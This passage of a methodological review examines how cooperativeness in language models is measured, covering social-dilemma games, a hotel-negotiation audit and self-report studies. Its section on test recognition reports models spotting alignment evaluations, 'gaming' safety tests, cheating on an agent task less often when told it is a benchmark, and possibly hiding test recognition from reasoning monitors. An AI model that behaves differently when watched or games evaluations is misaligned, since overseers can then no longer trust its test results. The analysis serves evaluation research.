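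The scale from the joint optimum to the selfish equilibrium describes how models play, but Kumar and colleagues did not use it to predict the reports. They used each model's average behaviour in each game. The table gives the predicted change in a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model is one standard deviation higher on that behaviour and the same on everything else:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
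|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units drawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with punishment: tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The published intervals exclude zero for all but one of these effects (+0.043). The regression controls for model size, reasoning, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct property that general ability does not explain. The O-Ring effects are indeed larger than those of instruction-following (+0.005, +0.084 and +0.057).

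### One trait or six predictors

If one general trait were responsible, more cooperative play should go with better reports in most games. The O-Ring game is the only one whose effect has the same sign for all three outcomes. The two common-pool games differ only in the punishment stage, yet they have opposite effects on accuracy and quality. Kumar and colleagues think this shows how models respond to the threat of punishment. The opposite effects could also come from putting two nearly identical games into one regression, where each estimated effect depends on the small differences between them.

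Mixed signs do not rule out a general trait, since this kind of regression estimates what each game adds to the other five. If a model were one standard deviation more cooperative in every game except O-Ring, where the cooperative choice is a middle value, its predicted accuracy would rise by 0.014, quality would fall by 0.006 and completeness would fall by 0.741. The last figure is too large to take literally on a scale from 0 to 1. Nothing in these estimates suggests that general cooperativeness improves a team's report.

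The O-Ring result is the most consistent, but its meaning is unclear. Kumar and colleagues describe models that draw more units as greedy or as withdrawing from the joint effort. Under the game's instructions, however, drawing units is the productive effort and the player pays for it, so a selfish player who expected the project to fail would draw nothing.

High numbers may instead mean that a model does not distinguish between the games. Some of the smallest models, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, chose nearly maximum effort in the weakest-link game, and gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where 1 is enough. This looks like response bias. If these models also drew nearly 10 units in the O-Ring game, the O-Ring score would partly identify models that choose high numbers everywhere, although the controls for size and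 for the other games should remove some of that effect.

The published intervals are also probably too narrow. Each model has only one set of game scores but appears in about 85 of the 3,473 combinations, and the regression equation has no term for what those combinations share beyond its predictors. If errors for combinations that include the same model correlate at just 0.1, the intervals should be about three times as wide. All three O-Ring effects would remain statistically significant with the wider intervals, but the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy would not.

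An intervention in the same study casts further doubt on a causal link, because its effect in the games mostly did not carry over to the work. Prompting models to think about the minds of others moved their play towards the joint optimum by 0.035. The same kind of prompt raised the completeness of reports by only 0.023 and had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether wording mattered, and found a difference of only 0.007 between two prompts. They describe the change as a single closing phrase, "Now make your decision" against "Please make your decision now", although their appendix also contains a more thorough rewording. Whichever rewording they tested, the figure is an average over models, so it could be close to zero even if the new wording made half the models more cooperative and the other half less.

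Finally, the scientific project is not a social dilemma. Agents learn from the prompt that the project fails if the shared budget runs out, and they are offered no private reward for using more than a fair share. The study therefore tests whether games predict teamwork among agents with a common goal. To test whether games predict cooperation among agents that work for competing companies, researchers would need a criterion task in which agents gain by acting selfishly.

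### The criterion can fail too

A realistic task can still be an invalid criterion. Zhu and Chang (2026) found this when they audited their own hotel-booking simulation in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated over a room and extras such as breakfast or late checkout. The researchers wanted to test whether two marketplace rules would increase welfare, meaning the combined gain of buyer and seller. One rule hid the buyer's budget and alternatives from the seller, and the other stopped the seller from forcing extras into the basic price.

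In the first version, the rules appeared to help at every model size. But sellers under the rules listed extras separately and buyers could choose among them, while other sellers had to offer a single package to take or leave. Zhu and Chang then gave everyone the same offer format and the same way of choosing:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Welfare gain, original version | Welfare gain, same format for all |
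|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Most of the original gain had come from the format. In the corrected version, only the loss for the middle-sized model was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Repeating the conversations weakened the original finding further. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers with the largest gains in the corrected 14-billion-parameter version and ran each negotiation three more times. Their average gain fell from +229 to +37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to +109.3. Some drop was likely because Zhu and Chang had picked the most extreme results, but a study that ran each conversation only once could have reported those four buyers as successes.

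The sellers may also not have been pursuing profit. With the standard instruction to act in their own interest, they earned 57.5 on average. When the prompt pressed them harder to make a profit, they asked more probing questions but earned only 33.8. Zhu and Chang call this result inconclusive because it comes from three buyers with two runs each. It is still a warning for cooperation research, because a seller that tries to exploit its partner and fails can look generous in the results.

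Zhu and Chang dealt with this by adding sellers that followed a fixed program. The rules gave buyers an extra 44.0 whether the seller maximised profit or forced wasteful extras on them. But total welfare fell by 24.5 with the profit-maximising seller and rose by 18.7 with the seller that forced extras. Measuring only the buyers' gain would not have shown this difference.

The same method would suit tests of teamwork. Before using a workplace task to validate a cooperation score, researchers could insert agents programmed to hoard, share or follow instructions blindly, and check that the task distinguishes between them.

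### What models report and what they do

Asking a model how cooperative it is would be easier than running any game. Contreras tested whether a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour, using a questionnaire that covers habits specific to language models. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary requests five times. On the questionnaire's five factors, 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and a panel of language models rated every reply.

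| Factor | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to people's ratings. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report scored it as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

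Noise in the human ratings explains little of this. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more, but after correcting for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five factors were still between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity was higher, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and models with higher self-reported verbosity did not clearly write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

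The questionnaire had passed the usual internal checks, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every factor, but Contreras stresses that such reliability is not evidence of validity. Even within self-report, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency produced nearly unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Agreement between different tests is also not enough to show that scores predict behavior outside the test. Jung et al. gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Sexism scores correlated with racism scores at 0.47, benevolent sexism correlated with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism correlated with concern for fairness at −0.37. All three correlations are in the direction theory predicts, though with only 17 models the confidence interval around 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.8.

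Jung et al. then had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with this behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced test scores tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. One explanation is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, but a request for a reference letter does not. Similarly, a prisoner's dilemma might trigger whatever a model has learned about famous games, while a request to share a dataset would not.

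The letters are an imperfect criterion because the researchers scored them by counting stereotyped words such as "warm". But Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap when they tested behaviour that was much more closely related to the questionnaire statements. They turned each statement into realistic requests for advice with two possible answers, and three people checked that one answer supported the statement and the other opposed it. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

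That comparison of levels is not conclusive, because the midpoint of a rating scale may not correspond to 50% of recommendations. Self-reports also often failed to predict how models ranked against one another, which is stronger evidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues limited this analysis to dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that an obvious right answer would not hide a model's own tendency.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked instead for links within each model. They varied the system prompt and the randomness of replies, and tested whether a model behaved differently in conditions where it rated its own personality differently. The tasks measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy in 12 models. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, more than the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant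 links went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Agreeableness, the trait closest to cooperativeness, did best, with 62% of its links in the human direction, but its interval included 50%. Among the models, only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%. A persona prompt telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (p = 0.67), although one would expect an agreeable person to be more sycophantic.

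None of these studies included a social dilemma, and games measure choices rather than self-descriptions. The failures they found are therefore strong evidence against asking models how cooperative they are, but weaker evidence against using games. However, a one-round game with no real stakes resembles a questionnaire in that the model only writes down what it would choose. People's behaviour in games has also been inconsistently related to their cooperation in daily life, even though they play for real money.

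### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluation and real use are then two different contexts in the measurement invariance sense, and researchers usually have scores from only one.

In some safety tests, models now very often recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

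The 96% figure concerns one model in alignment tests, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. The figure therefore does not show that cooperation scores are wrong, but it does mean that researchers can no longer count on having comparison trials in which the model suspects nothing. A prisoner's dilemma with numbered rounds and a payoff table is also easier to recognise as a test than most alignment scenarios.

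*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tasks were long, and the agents had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better because they were being tested.

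Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose.

A model has a reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the dilemma is a test of strategy, and a reason to cooperate if it thinks the dilemma is a test of ethics. Two models with the same disposition could therefore get very different scores because they guessed differently about what was being tested. Researchers could check for this by giving each model the same dilemma three times, once with no explanation, once described as a test of cooperation, and once described as a test of strategic skill. If the models' ranking changed between versions, the benchmark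 would partly be measuring how models interpret the test.

There is some evidence that newer models react differently even to being told about a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task in which AI agents could cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
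|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both versions, so the ranking stayed the same, but the gap doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls them very tentative. If they hold up, the size of a difference between two models in a test may be a poor guide to its size in use, because the test affects one model more than the other.

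Researchers often check whether a model has recognised a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so comparing test scores with records of real use is a better check than counting mentions.

### Specific properties or more games

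The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a post by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that testing models on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to help. Simple games do not resemble real settings, while complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Framing affects the results, the famous games are probably in models' training data, and models may recognise the test. Models may also cooperate only because they pursue goals too poorly to be strategic, which would give false reassurance about more competent successors.

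Tilli proposes studying the properties that produce cooperation or its failure. Candidates include altruism, keeping commitments at a cost, judging whether others are trustworthy, willingness to punish people who break norms, and how easily others can exploit the agent. Researchers would study how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and measure how much of it a given agent has. As an example of studying a property's effects, Tilli cites an experiment in which models managed a shared resource more sustainably after considering what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

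GPT-4o may have cooperated in CoopEval's one-shot games out of generosity, at random or by mistake. Separate tests of altruism and of strategic reasoning could help to distinguish these explanations. A model that cooperates out of generosity should go on doing so as it becomes more capable, but one that cooperates by mistake may stop.

However, each property is itself a construct, with the same measurement problems as cooperativeness. For example, some models' gifts in the dictator game, an obvious test of altruism, depended on how the prompt addressed the model. A narrower definition makes it easier to write varied items, but it does not ensure that they measure the property the same way in every context. The effect of one property may also depend on the others. Trusting its partners helps an agent that can recognise cheats but harms one that cannot, so adding up separate scores could give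 the wrong prediction.

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that a neglected or badly defined property could undermine the approach, and would keep simulated dilemmas as a check. Researchers would predict from the agents' properties what should happen in a dilemma, then run it to see whether they were right. They could use the result to prove a theory wrong, which they could not do with a cooperation rate alone.

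Another argument for games is speed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, playing all six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project. (They write in their introduction that games are 67 times faster, but these times give a ratio of about seven.) They estimate that a stable profile takes around 20 repetitions, or about as long as three projects. A company choosing among dozens of models could use the games to draw up a shortlist and then test only the shortlisted models on its real work.

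A screen of this kind must predict results for models that were not used to build it, even if it does not measure a trait. Kumar and colleagues' regression explains 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness among the models it was fitted to. With six games and five measures of ability for 41 models, some of that fit is bound to be due to chance. Researchers could leave out one developer's models at a time, predict the scores of their reports from the remaining models, and compare these predictions with those from ability scores alone. The games take just 1.5 minutes, but running them would be a waste if they did not improve on the ability scores.
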